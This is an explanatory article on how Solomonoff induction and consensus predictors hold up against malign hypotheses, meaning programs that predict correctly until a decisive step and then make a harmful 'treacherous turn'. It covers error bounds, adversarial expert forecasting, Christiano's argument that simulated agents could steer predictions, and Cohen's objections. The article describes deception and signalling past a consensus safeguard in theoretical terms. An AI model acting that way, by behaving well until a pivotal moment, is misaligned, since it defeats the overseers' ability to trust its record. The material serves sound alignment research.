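# How well Solomonoff induction and consensus predictors withstand malign hypotheses

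## Solomonoff induction, malign hypotheses and consensus

Solomonoff induction, which the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, is an idealized general method for predicting how a sequence will continue. It treats every computer program as a candidate explanation of the data, gives shorter programs more weight, and averages the predictions of all the programs that still fit. A consensus predictor can start from the same programs, but it answers only to the extent that the leading ones agree. Otherwise it abstains or asks a trusted source. AI safety researchers compare the two because they worry about programs that predict accurately for a long time and then err when the error does damage.

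Suppose people rely on a predictor that has been right a million times in a row. One of the programs it still gives weight to has matched the correct program at every step so far but will give a different answer at step 1,000,001. Because the two programs have made the same predictions, nothing in the first million observations counts against the one that will diverge. Its influence on the next answer depends on its initial weight and on how the predictor uses the weights.

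### Programs as hypotheses

The basic task is to predict a string of 0s and 1s one bit at a time. At each step the predictor assigns a probability to the next bit, then receives the actual bit. Restricting the data to bits loses little generality, since text, images and measurements can all be encoded that way. A hypothesis, or world-model, is any program or probability distribution that predicts the next observation from the past ones.

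Each hypothesis $i$ begins with a prior weight $w(i)$, its share of belief before any data. Write $\mu_i(x)$ for the probability that hypothesis $i$ gives to the whole observed sequence $x$. As Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, sets it out, a mixture predictor combines these into

$$\xi(x)=\sum_i w(i)\,\mu_i(x),$$

and its probability that the next bit is $b$ is

$$\xi(b\mid x)=\frac{\xi(xb)}{\xi(x)}=\sum_i w(i\mid x)\,\mu_i(b\mid x), \qquad w(i\mid x)=\frac{w(i)\,\mu_i(x)}{\xi(x)}.$$

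The formula for the posterior weight $w(i\mid x)$ is Bayes' rule. After each observation, the rule multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to what happened, then rescales all the weights to sum to 1. The update uses only past predictions, so what a program would do in circumstances that have not yet come up does not affect its weight.

Data cannot supply the prior weights. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give a small example. An unknown function maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range, and three observations show that it takes 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Exactly $19^{16}$ functions fit these observations, and equal numbers of them give each of the 19 possible values at 0. Most people would guess the function that returns its input, which gives 0. But the remainder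 of $x+(x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$ after division by 19 fits the observations just as well and gives 9. This second function is harmless, but like the program with the rule for step 1,000,001, it agrees with the obvious answer on every observed input and differs from it elsewhere.

Solomonoff's preference is for short programs. Take a universal machine, meaning a computer that can run any program, and feed it coin flips. The chance that the flips spell out one particular program of $n$ bits is $2^{-n}$, and that is the program's weight. The probability of a sequence $x$ is then

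$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)},$$

where the sum runs over the minimal programs $p$ whose output on the machine $U$ begins with $x$, and $\ell(p)$ is the length of $p$. Some of these programs are deterministic. Others, as Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, point out, read their later bits as random numbers and use them to sample from a probability distribution, so the sum covers uncertain hypotheses too. They also note that $M$ agrees, up to a constant factor, with a mixture over distributions in which each has a weight of 2 to the power minus the length of its shortest description.

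The length of a program depends on the programming language. *Realism about the external world* (2026) gives the standard reassurance that the probabilities any two universal machines assign to a sequence stay within fixed constant factors of each other, however long the sequence grows. But the constants can be huge, and Sterkenburg observes that for any one finite sequence, the ratio can take any value if one is free to pick the machines afterwards. This matters more for malign hypotheses than for most uses of the theory, because whether a sound program outweighs a malign one depends on such ratios.

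### A worked example

Three hypotheses are enough to show the mechanics. Coin gives each bit an even chance of being 1. Steady predicts 1 every time. Switch predicts 1 for the first ten steps and 0 at the eleventh. Suppose their lengths are 2, 3 and 4 bits (real programs are far longer), which gives raw weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. The prior weights below are these raw weights rescaled to sum to 1. The data are ten 1s in a row.

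| Hypothesis | Prior weight | Probability it gave to ten 1s | Posterior weight | Its probability for an eleventh 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 0.571 | 1/1024 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| Steady | 0.286 | 1 | 0.666 | 1 |
| Switch | 0.143 | 1 | 0.333 | 0 |

Coin started with the most weight and now has almost none. Steady and Switch have both gained weight, but the ratio between them is still 2 to 1, because evidence changes the relative weight of two hypotheses only where their predictions differ. The ratio would still be 2 to 1 after a million 1s if Switch's rule applied at step 1,000,001 and its length stayed the same.

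The program lengths in the toy example give Switch too much weight, though. Specifying an arbitrary step among the first million takes about 20 bits, so a program that adds a rule to Steady to change its behaviour at that step would have roughly a millionth of Steady's weight. If every malign hypothesis were a correct program with such a rule added, each one would barely move the average. The serious worry is about shorter programs that produce the same behaviour, perhaps even ones shorter than the correct program, and whether any exist is disputed.

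### Averaging, following the best, or requiring agreement

A mixture predictor averages the hypotheses' predictions, using the posterior weights in the table. It gives an eleventh 1 a probability of about 66.6 percent and a 0 a probability of about 33.4 percent. Solomonoff induction works the same way, but with infinitely many hypotheses instead of three.

A maximum a posteriori (MAP) predictor uses only the hypothesis with the highest posterior weight. Here that is Steady, so it predicts 1 with certainty. If the lengths of Steady and Switch were exchanged, making Switch the shorter program, MAP would predict 0 with certainty, while the mixture would put 66.6 percent on 0. After ten correct predictions, neither method indicates that the eleventh is different.

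A consensus predictor first picks out its top set, the hypotheses whose posterior weight is above a threshold. With a threshold of one percent, the top set is Steady and Switch. They disagree completely about the eleventh bit, so the predictor abstains and queries a trusted source, whichever of the two has more weight. If the answer is 1, Switch drops to zero and Steady holds 99.9 percent of the weight. The other two predictors would make the same correction after seeing the bit, but they would already have made a prediction, and someone might have acted on it.

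*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) presents a version that can still act when its models only partly agree. The system imitates a demonstrator, a person or policy whose actions it tries to predict and whom it can query. Its probability of taking an action is the lowest probability that any model in the top set assigns to that action, and it queries the demonstrator with the remaining probability. If one model gives 1 a probability of 0.7 and another gives it 0.6, the system outputs 1 with probability 0.6, outputs 0 with probability 0.3, and queries with probability 0.1.

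### What makes a hypothesis malign

Switch is a counter attached to a rule. It has no aims or inner life, but if the eleventh prediction were the one that mattered, it would do all the harm that a scheming program could do. A malign hypothesis is therefore defined by its behaviour. It predicts well until a chosen moment and then errs in a way that causes harm. "Chosen" means only that something in the program fixes the moment, such as a clock, a test for some condition in the data, or an elaborate simulation of beings who make plans.

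In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021), an essay on the alignment research forum LessWrong, Abram Demski similarly applies the term to hypotheses that produce catastrophic output, whether or not they contain anything that searches for ways to reach a goal. He also uses "treacherous turn" for the moment when the good behaviour stops, even if there was no intentional deception, though other writers often include deception in the definition.

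A malign hypothesis makes its mistakes where they would do serious harm, whereas an ordinary bad hypothesis makes mistakes that have no particular connection with what is at stake. A good average record is therefore weak evidence that a predictor is safe. If it is wrong once in a million steps, its safety depends on which step that was.

This topic is part of inner alignment, the problem of ensuring that what a learning process selects does not pursue goals of its own. The learning process here has a good objective, accurate prediction, and scores hypotheses on it without error. Demski argues that it can still select a malign hypothesis. A rich space of hypotheses will contain some malign ones, and some of those will score very well. A powerful search keeps only hypotheses that score very well, so there is a chance that it ends up with a malign one. The argument includes no estimate of that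 chance. Demski's complaint is that nobody has proved it is small, in a setting where one might have expected a proof.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth disputed the label in a comment on the essay. He argued that if a predictor with the wrong prior falls under a malign program's influence even when its search is perfect, then the designers specified the wrong thing, which is a failure of outer alignment (the problem of stating the right objective). Demski replied that both sides agree the prior needs fixing and differ mainly over the name. His other point matters more for comparing predictors. He said the fault is unusual for a prior because the usual tests look at average error, while the concern here is rare and catastrophic errors.

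### An ideal that no computer can run

Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, and an argument that Sterkenburg adapts from the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows that no computable predictor can take its place, because none eventually gets every computable sequence right. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by running the predictor and always choosing a next bit to which it assigns a probability of at most 1/2. This procedure is computable, so the sequence is too, but the predictor never does better than a coin toss on it. A computer can produce estimates that approach Solomonoff's probabilities in the limit, but nobody using them can tell how close the current estimate is, or even whether it is better than the last.

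Researchers disagree about how relevant Solomonoff induction is to real machine learning. Ebtekar and colleagues call it a formal optimum for inference with infinite computing power, and they see evidence that the most advanced AI systems roughly approximate it. Sterkenburg doubts that "approximate" means much here, because for any computable method, one can choose a universal machine and a set of limits under which that method counts as an approximation. If Sterkenburg is right, it would take further argument to show that a weakness in Solomonoff induction also affects neural networks. Solomonoff induction is still a useful test case because it has no resource limits. If malign hypotheses could take over a predictor that considers every program and never miscalculates, more computing power alone would not keep them out.

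### Cohen's contrast

In February 2021 Michael Cohen, then at Oxford, announced the work with Hutter and Nanda in a LessWrong post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. The post proposed limiting what a malign hypothesis could accomplish by having the system ask for help when plausible models disagree. Demski's essay, published that May, criticized this "consensus algorithm" among other things. Demski granted that if one of the leading hypotheses is benign and at least as accurate as the rest, the malign ones can only agree with it or block the output. But he thought it was a decisive objection that a malign hypothesis could use blocking to influence when the system asks for help, and so send a signal to the outside world.

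Cohen replied in the comments that a malign model could use this channel only once, since the wrong prediction that triggered the query would also eliminate the model. More generally, he argued that a Solomonoff predictor and a consensus predictor differ in kind if a single malign world-model could derail the first, while derailing the second would take "a supermajority of malign world-models, aligned with each other".

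The "if" is Cohen's own, and he was inclined to doubt the first part. In the same exchange he said that even single-best prediction probably solves inner alignment in theory, and described his interest in consensus as a hedge against being wrong. He has since gone further. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject the best-known account of how a malign hypothesis could come to look plausible to a predictor.

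The claims about Solomonoff induction and consensus need separate testing, because either could be wrong while the other is right. A malign model with one percent of the posterior weight can shift a mixture's prediction by at most one percentage point, so a single model can derail Solomonoff induction only if it holds a large share of the weight when it errs. The error bounds that defenders of the method rely on limit how often that can happen. The term "supermajority" understates the protection that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's consensus rule offers in theory. Their system takes the minimum over the top set, so one sound model there is enough to stop the system from producing, on its own, an answer which that model rules out. If no sound model remains in the top set, that protection is lost, and safety depends on whether the remaining malign models would all make the same error at the same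 step.

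## The case that the error bound protects Solomonoff induction

The best defence of Solomonoff induction is a theorem that bounds its total error. If the true process is among the hypotheses and starts with prior weight $w$, the mixture's total error over an infinite sequence has a fixed limit that depends only on $w$, no matter how many malign hypotheses there are or what they predict. Malign hypotheses can therefore mislead the mixture only a limited number of times, and that number is small if the truth has a fairly short program.

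### Deriving the bound

Take a sequence that follows a fixed rule, so that the true hypothesis gives probability 1 to every bit that occurs. The mixture's probability for the first $n$ bits is a sum over all the hypotheses. The truth contributes $w\times 1$ to this sum and no other term is negative, so

$$\xi(x_1\ldots x_n)\ \ge\ w .$$

Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, calls this property dominance. The rest is arithmetic. Write $p_t$ for the probability that the mixture gave to the bit that actually occurred at step $t$. The probability of the whole sequence is the product of these numbers, so $p_1p_2\cdots p_n\ge w$. Taking logarithms gives

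$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}-\ln p_t\ \le\ \ln\frac{1}{w}.$$

Each term on the left is the log loss at one step, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the mixture gave to the correct bit. The loss is zero when $p = 1$ and grows as $p$ shrinks. Because $1-p$ is never more than $-\ln p$, the probabilities the mixture gives to wrong bits also add up to at most $\ln(1/w)$. If the predictor samples each bit from the mixture, this sum is its expected number of errors.

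If the predictor instead outputs whichever bit it considers more likely, it can be wrong only when $p_t\le 1/2$, and then the log loss is at least $\ln 2$. The number of wrong best guesses is therefore at most $\ln(1/w)/\ln 2=\log_2(1/w)$. If the true hypothesis has weight $2^{-100}$, the predictor makes at most 100 wrong best guesses, or at most about 69 expected errors if it samples, however long the sequence is.

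When the sequence involves chance, even the true hypothesis $\mu$ cannot foresee every bit, so the comparison is between the mixture's probabilities and the true ones. By dominance, the ratio $\mu(x)/\xi(x)$ is at most $1/w$ on every sequence, so the expected value of its logarithm is at most $\ln(1/w)$. That logarithm is a sum of one term per step. The expected value of each term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, and it is at least as large as the squared difference between them. Hence

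$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbf{E}\sum_{a}\bigl(\mu(a\mid x_{<t})-\xi(a\mid x_{<t})\bigr)^2\ \le\ \ln\frac{1}{w},$$

where $x_{<t}$ is everything before step $t$ and $a$ runs over the possible next symbols. As Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, point out, the expected number of steps at which the two differ by more than $\varepsilon$ is then at most $\ln(1/w)/\varepsilon^2$. With a weight of $2^{-100}$ and a difference of ten percentage points, that is about 6,900 steps in all of time.

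Changing the prior would not help much. Hutter shows that any other prior computable by a short program improves on Solomonoff's bound by at most a constant. For most possible truths, every predictor makes at least a number of errors roughly proportional to the length of the truth's shortest description.

### Ten bits shorter, ten bits longer

Suppose the truth has weight $2^{-100}$ and a malign hypothesis has weight $2^{-90}$, because its program is ten bits shorter. The two agree until step $T$, by which time the data have ruled out every other hypothesis. At $T$ the truth predicts 1 and the malign hypothesis predicts 0. The malign hypothesis has $2^{10}=1024$ times the weight of the truth, so the mixture gives 0 a probability of 1024/1025, or 99.9 percent. The bit is 1, which rules out the malign hypothesis. Only the truth remains, so the mixture makes no further mistakes.

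If the malign program is ten bits longer than the truth instead, with weight $2^{-110}$, the shares are the other way round.

| Malign prior weight | Malign share at step $T$ | Likeliest output | Chance that a sampled output is wrong | Log loss at $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2^{-90}$ | 99.9% | Wrong | 99.9% | 10 bits |
| $2^{-110}$ | 0.1% | Right | 0.1% | 0.001 bits |

In the $2^{-90}$ case, the mixture loses all the bits that the bound allows. If the prior weights sum to 1, it has lost about 90 bits by step $T$ in ruling out the other hypotheses, and it loses the last ten through its mistake at $T$.

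A series of malign hypotheses could cause more wrong guesses. Suppose their weights are $2^{-1}$, $2^{-2}$ and so on down to $2^{-99}$, and they start predicting falsely one at a time, heaviest first. Each has slightly more weight than all the remaining hypotheses together, so the likeliest output is wrong 99 times before the true hypothesis has the most weight. The limit of 100 is therefore almost exact. But each malign hypothesis needs about twice the weight of the next, and very few can have weights like that.

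A predictor that takes the likeliest output ignores a malign minority, but a malign hypothesis with just over half the weight controls it. A predictor that samples can be led into error by any malign hypothesis, with a chance proportional to that hypothesis's weight, and small chances add up. For example, suppose the truth has weight $2^{-100}$ and there are 1,024 malign hypotheses of weight $2^{-110}$, each of which first predicts wrongly at a different step. The likeliest output is never wrong, but a predictor that samples has an even chance of making at least one error, because the malign hypotheses together weigh as much as the truth.

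For ordinary accuracy, predicting the most likely output is better than sampling. If a bit is 1 with probability 0.9, always guessing 1 is wrong 10 percent of the time, while sampling from the correct probabilities is wrong 18 percent of the time. Hutter proves in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* that Solomonoff prediction that always outputs its best guess is optimal among all prediction schemes, apart from corrections that grow only as a square root.

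### Following only the leading hypothesis

The logarithm in the bound comes from averaging over hypotheses. A predictor that uses only the single most probable hypothesis (MAP) has a much weaker guarantee. When every hypothesis makes definite predictions, each wrong guess eliminates a hypothesis that ranked at least as high as the true one and so had a prior weight of at least $w$. The weights sum to at most 1, so there are fewer than $1/w$ errors. If the true hypothesis has weight $2^{-100}$, the limit is about $10^{30}$ errors, compared with 100 with averaging. Poland and Hutter prove a bound of the same order for hypotheses that involve chance, with a total expected squared error of at most $21/w$.

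Their example of how badly the single-best predictor can do is a succession of treacherous turns. It has $N$ hypotheses of equal weight. The true one always predicts 1, and the others predict 1 until they switch to 0, with one switching at each step, starting at step 1. Until the last of them has switched, the next to switch is always tied for the lead. If ties go to that hypothesis, the single-best predictor is wrong $N-1$ times in a row, which is 999,999 errors with a million hypotheses. The mixture gives the first hypothesis to switch only a one-in-a-million share, and its expected number of sampled errors over the whole run is about 13.

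Poland and Hutter also consider a class of biased coins for which the single-best predictor's total error is again of order $1/w$, but the error at each step shrinks steadily. They call this tolerable in practice, unlike the succession of defectors, where the error stays large for a number of steps of order $1/w$. They also note that common machine learning methods, such as fitting one neural network with a complexity penalty and then relying on it, roughly amount to single-best prediction. A defence based on the mixture's bound does not automatically cover those methods.

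### Experts that lie on purpose

Research on prediction with expert advice has tested weighted averaging against deliberate liars. *Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert* (Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues, 2020) studies a forecaster that takes a weighted average of two experts' predictions of a bit. After each step, the forecaster multiplies the weight of any expert that was wrong by a fixed factor $\epsilon<1$. One expert is honest and is right with probability $q$. The other knows the true bit in advance and tries to maximize the forecaster's total loss, where the loss at each step is the distance between the forecast and the bit.

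Etesami and colleagues prove that if the malicious expert must fix its whole plan in advance, always lying is close to the best it can do over a long run. But constant lying drives the malicious expert's weight toward zero, so the forecaster ends up following the honest expert and loses about $1-q$ per step, the same as if it had listened to the honest expert alone.

A malicious expert does more damage if it can adapt. It tells the truth while its weight is low, gains weight whenever the honest expert errs, and then uses that weight to back a lie. Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang (2020) prove in *Malicious Experts versus the Multiplicative Weights Algorithm in Online Prediction* that this raises the long-run loss above $1-q$, though never above $1-q^2$. With $q=0.9$ and $\epsilon=1/2$, a simple strategy of lying when the two weights are equal and telling the truth after its relative weight falls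 raises the forecaster's loss from 0.1 to 0.115 per step, compared with an upper bound of 0.19.

Bayraktar and colleagues propose reducing the penalties over time, in proportion to $1/\sqrt t$, and conclude that the long-run loss then returns to $1-q$. The theorem they rely on applies to a forecaster that uses the current penalty to recalculate the weights from the experts' whole records at each step. But the update rule printed in their paper keeps the old weights and applies the milder penalty only to new mistakes, which a malicious expert can exploit. Suppose the malicious expert tells the truth for the first $s$ of $N$ steps and then always lies. The logarithm of its weight relative to the honest expert's rises in proportion to $(1-q)\sqrt s$ and then falls in proportion to $q(\sqrt N-\sqrt s)$. The rise and fall are equal when $s=q^2N$. With $q=0.9$, the expert can tell the truth for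 81 percent of the run and lie for 19 percent, and the forecaster follows it almost throughout, losing about 0.19 per step. Recalculating the weights from the whole records removes this weakness.

Solomonoff induction is harder to exploit in this way. Bayes' rule never reduces its penalties for bad predictions, and a hypothesis that gave the actual outcome probability zero has zero weight from then on. A hypothesis also has no advance access to the outcomes of a truly random process, whereas the malicious expert does. If the true hypothesis generates the data, the chance that a rival's weight relative to it ever grows a thousandfold is at most one in a thousand. A weighted average of predictions can therefore withstand deliberate deception if it updates the weights properly.

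### When the error comes, and what it costs

The bound limits the number of errors but not when they happen. Hutter writes that, after a fixed number of observations, the total bounds "give no guarantee on the next instance". The only general limit he could derive for a single step is very weak. Up to a constant factor, the probability the mixture gives to the wrong bit at step $n$ is at most $2^{2k-K(n)}$, where $k$ is the length of the shortest program for the sequence and $K(n)$ is the length of the shortest program for the number $n$. If $k$ is 100, this limit is uninformative until $K(n)$ passes 200, which takes more than $2^{180}$ steps.

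Hutter also shows that the mixture never becomes equally sure of every step. After a long run of 1s, the probability it gives to a 0 at step $n$ is about $2^{-K(n)}$. This is higher when $n$ has a short description, so it is higher at step $2^{20}$ than at an ordinary step nearby. A program that behaves well until step $2^{20}$ needs few extra bits to specify when to start misbehaving, so a malign hypothesis loses less prior weight if it first misbehaves at a step that is easy to describe.

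The bound also doesn't account for how bad an error can be. Hutter extends it from errors to losses, on a scale where the worst possible outcome of any one step counts as 1. If someone who knew the truth would lose nothing, a predictor that acts on the mixture loses at most $2\ln(1/w)$ in total. For a weight of $2^{-100}$, this allows a loss equal to about 139 worst-case outcomes, which is reassuring if the worst outcome is a spoiled email but not if it is a catastrophe.

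The timing of malign errors stops mattering once the truth has nearly all the posterior weight. The derivation also works from any later step, with the truth's posterior weight in place of its prior weight. If a fixed rule generates the sequence and the truth already has 99.9 percent of the weight, the most likely output will never be wrong again, and the chance that sampling ever produces another error is at most 0.1 percent. But more data cannot raise the truth's weight relative to a rival while the two make the same predictions. If the main rival has agreed with the truth so far, their relative weights are still those set by the prior. Protection at the critical step therefore depends on how the prior divides weight between the truth and its malign imitators.

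### Does experience wear malign hypotheses down?

Defenders reply that the total bound exaggerates the danger to a predictor that has already seen a lot of data. Hutter gives the example of a sequence that repeats one picture. Describing the picture takes a million bits, and the total bound allows errors in proportion to that number. But once the predictor has seen the picture, describing the rest of the sequence takes only a few bits, and a separate bound on future errors shows that only a few errors remain. Most of the errors that the total bound allows are therefore for the period when the predictor is learning what the world is like, though the few that remain could still include the one that matters.

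Cole Wyeth's 2025 LessWrong post *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* also considers malign hypotheses that intervene around pivotal moments, which have short descriptions. The number of short descriptions is limited, so these moments become rarer as a sequence gets longer. A predictor that passes one after another without an intervention should come to doubt that any will occur. Wyeth thinks Solomonoff induction is probably not malign in practice, but concedes that this doubt could grow slowly, leaving malign hypotheses with some influence for many years.

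### Limits on length and running time

In the comments on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, one defender offers a version of the induction that a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs of some fixed length $N$, stops each after a fixed running time, and gives them all equal weight. Short programs still have an advantage, because a program that needs only $k$ bits can be padded to length $N$ in $2^{N-k}$ ways, which gives its copies a combined share of $2^{-k}$ of the total weight. The same proof then shows that the induction loses at most $k$ bits more than any predictor that fits within the limits and needs $k$ bits. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda similarly note that allowing only programs that run in linear time makes their imitation learner computable.

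A critic in the comments objects that the time limit would exclude our own universe, because simulating it exactly takes far too much computation. The critic says the winning program would have to be a shortcut, perhaps a general learning method with its own prior. The defender accepts this, but replies that scientists use shortcuts too and that the aim is a predictor that works. The bound supports this reply because it doesn't require the true process to be among the hypotheses, as long as some member of the mixture predicts well. Sterkenburg shows that on every possible sequence, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of any member by at most $\log(1/w)$, where $w$ is that member's weight.

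A time limit would presumably also exclude any malign program that has to simulate a universe of schemers, but not one that needs little computation, such as a good predictor with a hidden trigger. The critic asks how anyone could know that the winning shortcut has no goals of its own, and the defender points to the error bound. The critic replies that a predictor with goals would also have very low average error. It could keep its error "well below the bound" and save its deliberate mistakes for when they were useful. The time limit therefore makes the induction computable but doesn't prevent a malign program from choosing when to make its mistakes.

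### What has to be true outside the predictor

The last defence is that hypotheses can be malign only when the world contains the predictor or reacts to its outputs. In any computable world, no computable predictor can beat the mixture by more than a constant over the long run, so a malign hypothesis that uses its influence to mislead must lose that influence. However, the theorem assumes that the data come from a process within the hypothesis class. Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, so a world that contains the predictor or reacts to its outputs can fall outside that class. A malign hypothesis might keep its influence there, for example through self-fulfilling predictions. On this view, the real difficulty is building a predictor that can reason about a world that contains it, which is necessary anyway and would also solve the problem of malign hypotheses.

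The objection to this defence is that it fails under a much more ordinary condition, when nobody ever checks the answers to some important questions. The bound counts errors only on bits that the predictor later observes. If no correct answer arrives, a malign hypothesis loses no weight for a wrong one and can give wrong answers of that kind indefinitely. Checking every important answer afterwards would restore the limit on errors, but it would help only if people could recover from the first mistake. Alternatively, training examples with known answers could expose the malign hypothesis beforehand. They would have to include the situation that triggers its wrong answers, and look real enough that it answers wrongly in training.

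## The case that malign hypotheses could hold most of the weight

A malign hypothesis that has matched the correct program so far is dangerous at a decisive step if its program is about as short as the correct one, or shorter. In a 2016 blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that it could be shorter, even though having to make all the correct predictions and then do something else would seem to make it longer. (The universal prior is another name for Solomonoff's weighting of programs.) He suggested that the shortest program that reproduces our observations might simulate another universe, whose inhabitants have worked out what we observe and are copying it on purpose.

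Christiano retold the argument as a story in 2021, in the comments on Michael Cohen's critique, *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, a 2020 essay by the alignment researcher Mark Xu, goes through the same argument more slowly and adds rough numbers.

### How a detour can be shorter

Suppose the data come from a camera. The correct program simulates our universe and also contains a pointer, which is a set of instructions for finding the camera in the simulation and turning its readings into bits. The pointer may take many bits to state even if the laws of physics take few. Christiano imagines that our physics turned out to be Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules. A data file would then be a magnetic pattern on part of a hard drive that is moving across the grid. To find and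 read that file, a program would need a lot of code beyond the rules of the game.

Xu offers an analogy from programming, using a version of Python in which every character of a command has to appear ten times in a row. The shortest way to write almost any program is to spell out the command that runs ordinary Python that way, then write everything else normally. Similarly, a program might save bits by simulating a second universe if somebody there has put our data in a place that is easy to find.

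### The argument step by step

The malign program begins by simulating a universe whose laws and starting conditions have short descriptions. It can run for any length of time, since Solomonoff induction does not penalize running time. Life evolves, and some of its descendants eventually control much of their surroundings. This needs no extra code because it follows from the laws and starting conditions.

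These agents study their own physics and find that it is extremely simple in one model of computation. In Christiano's story, their physics is a Turing machine, an idealized computer, with only 22 states. The agents also know from simulating other civilizations that some civilizations define universal priors with such machines. They conclude that someone may be using a prior that gives their universe a lot of weight. If they care about what happens in other universes, they have a reason to influence that person's predictions.

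To decide which predictions are worth influencing, the agents next estimate who uses such a prior, what decisions those people face, and what data they will have seen by then. The agents also need a way to get their own message into the predictions. Any program that simulates their universe must include a rule for reading bits out of it. They can't observe the rule, but they can guess which rules are short and set up their universe so that many of those rules would read out the message. In the story, they run extreme high-energy experiments, build giant structures and set up vast numbers of cameras. Xu's example is a program that reports, every hour from the year 2100, whether there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon, so whoever controls the iron controls the program's output.

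The message is an accurate copy of the target's observations up to the decisive moment, then whatever continuation serves the agents. A program that reads it out matches the data at every step until then, so it keeps its weight relative to the correct program. The treacherous turn adds no bits to the program's length, because it comes from the agents' plans rather than from extra code. Xu gives this answer to the objection that a program that predicts well and then stops doing so must be longer than one that just predicts well.

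The argument applies even if nobody computes the universal prior, because Christiano has in mind a system that reasons about what the prior would predict. He says the agents would never find out whether their efforts had worked.

The argument concerns a large family of hypotheses that share a strategy. Xu says one simple universe with interested agents would be enough, but each such universe appears in many programs that differ in how they read bits out of it, and other programs simulate other universes. A mixture predictor adds up the weights of all these programs. A thousand malign programs, each ten bits longer than the correct one, together have about the same weight as the correct one. A single-best predictor would still follow the correct program in that case, because it is the shortest. The agents in different programs may want quite different things, so whether the programs would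 all err in the same way at the same step is a separate question.

### The accounting in bits

The comparison is between two sums:

$$L_{\text{correct}}=\text{our physics}+\text{pointer to our data},$$

$$L_{\text{malign}}=\text{their physics}+\text{pointer to their output}+\text{attempt}+\text{target}.$$

Physics here includes the starting conditions. "Attempt" is the cost of picking out the cases in which agents try this and succeed. If one civilization in a thousand does, that costs about ten bits. "Target" is the cost of picking out our sequence from all those the agents copy. If they divide their effort equally among $N$ sequences, it is $\log_2 N$ bits. When only these two programs still fit the data, the malign one has a share of

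$$\frac{1}{1+2^{\,L_{\text{malign}}-L_{\text{correct}}}}.$$

The claimed advantage of the malign program lies mostly in the target term. The correct program's pointer has to single out our camera from everything in the universe that could be read as data, nearly all of which matters to nobody. The agents consider only sequences that feed into important decisions. Xu guesses that they would care about between one in a million and one in a billion universes, those whose version of the prior favours them, and about one decision in a thousand. Together these restrictions would save between 30 and 40 bits. This saving is usually called the anthropic update, because it relies on the fact that somebody is using the prior to make a decision, which Solomonoff induction does not assume at the start.

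The following bit counts are invented for illustration.

| Item | Correct program | Malign program |
|---|---|---|
| Physics and starting conditions | 100 | 100 |
| Pointer to the data or output | 120 | 60 |
| Agents attempt this and succeed | none | 15 |
| Our sequence among a trillion targets | none | 40 |
| Total | 220 | 215 |

The malign program is five bits shorter than the correct one, so it has 32 times the weight, or 97 percent of their combined weight. If the pointer to the agents' output took 70 bits instead of 60, the malign program would be five bits longer and its share would be 3 percent. If the pointer took 60 bits but the agents had to spread their effort over a billion times as many sequences, the malign program's total length would rise to 245 bits and its share would fall to about one in 34 million.

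Existing estimates are nowhere near precise enough to settle a difference of five bits. Xu starts from the shortest known programs for the Game of Life, which range from 6 to 96 bytes depending on the language. He allows about 4 bytes of information for the rules, 8 for a starting pattern that could give rise to intelligent life and 2 for a way of reading out a cell. He rounds this up to 16 bytes, then gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes (80 to 8,000 bits) for a universe with such agents. He also estimates that the observations behind an important decision contain at least a million bytes, far more than the agents' universe would take to specify. But that doesn't settle how the agents' universe compares with the correct program, which may compress those observations just as well.

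One reviewer of Xu's essay complained that verbal arguments lose track of how many universes of agents have programs shorter than a given length, and how many users of the prior there are for them to target. Nobody in the exchange supplied these counts. But there are fewer than $2^m$ programs shorter than $m$ bits, so simple universes are scarce, and a universe can target more users only by giving less weight to each user.

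Adding copies of the target does not necessarily help the agents either. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, by Cole Wyeth, quotes a version of the argument from the LessWrong writer Wei Dai. In it, both universes have the same physics, and the simulators build a trillion replicas of our planet, with hidden nanobots to change crucial events. Dai argues that each replica would have about as much weight as the real planet, so together they would far outweigh it. Elsewhere in the discussion, Wyeth says that running a trillion simulations does not give a civilization a trillion times the weight of running one. A short program might find a lone simulation by searching for it, but picking out one of a trillion takes about 40 more bits, which cancels the gain from the extra copies.

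### Cohen's objections and his own estimates

Cohen doubts that the agents could control their universe's output at all. In his formal version, the simulated universe exists on a machine's working tapes, and the machine writes its predictions to a separate output tape that does not affect the working tapes. The agents can therefore never see what their universe has output. For every machine that writes a 1 in a given situation, there is an equally likely one that writes a 0. Cohen concludes that special-looking places in the agents' universe are no more likely than others to affect the output, and that the agents could not work out how to use those places, however intelligent they were.

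Christiano replies that the agents don't need to know which machine they are in. If a machine reads their signals with the 0s and 1s reversed, its output won't match our data and it is ruled out. His argument compares the combined weight of the machines that do read the message correctly with that of the machines that happen to read our camera correctly. The people who built the camera didn't know the output rule either, and they weren't trying to make their data easy to find. The only opposing consideration he sees is that the agents act late in the history of a large and complicated universe, which makes their signals harder to locate, but he thinks this effect is small.

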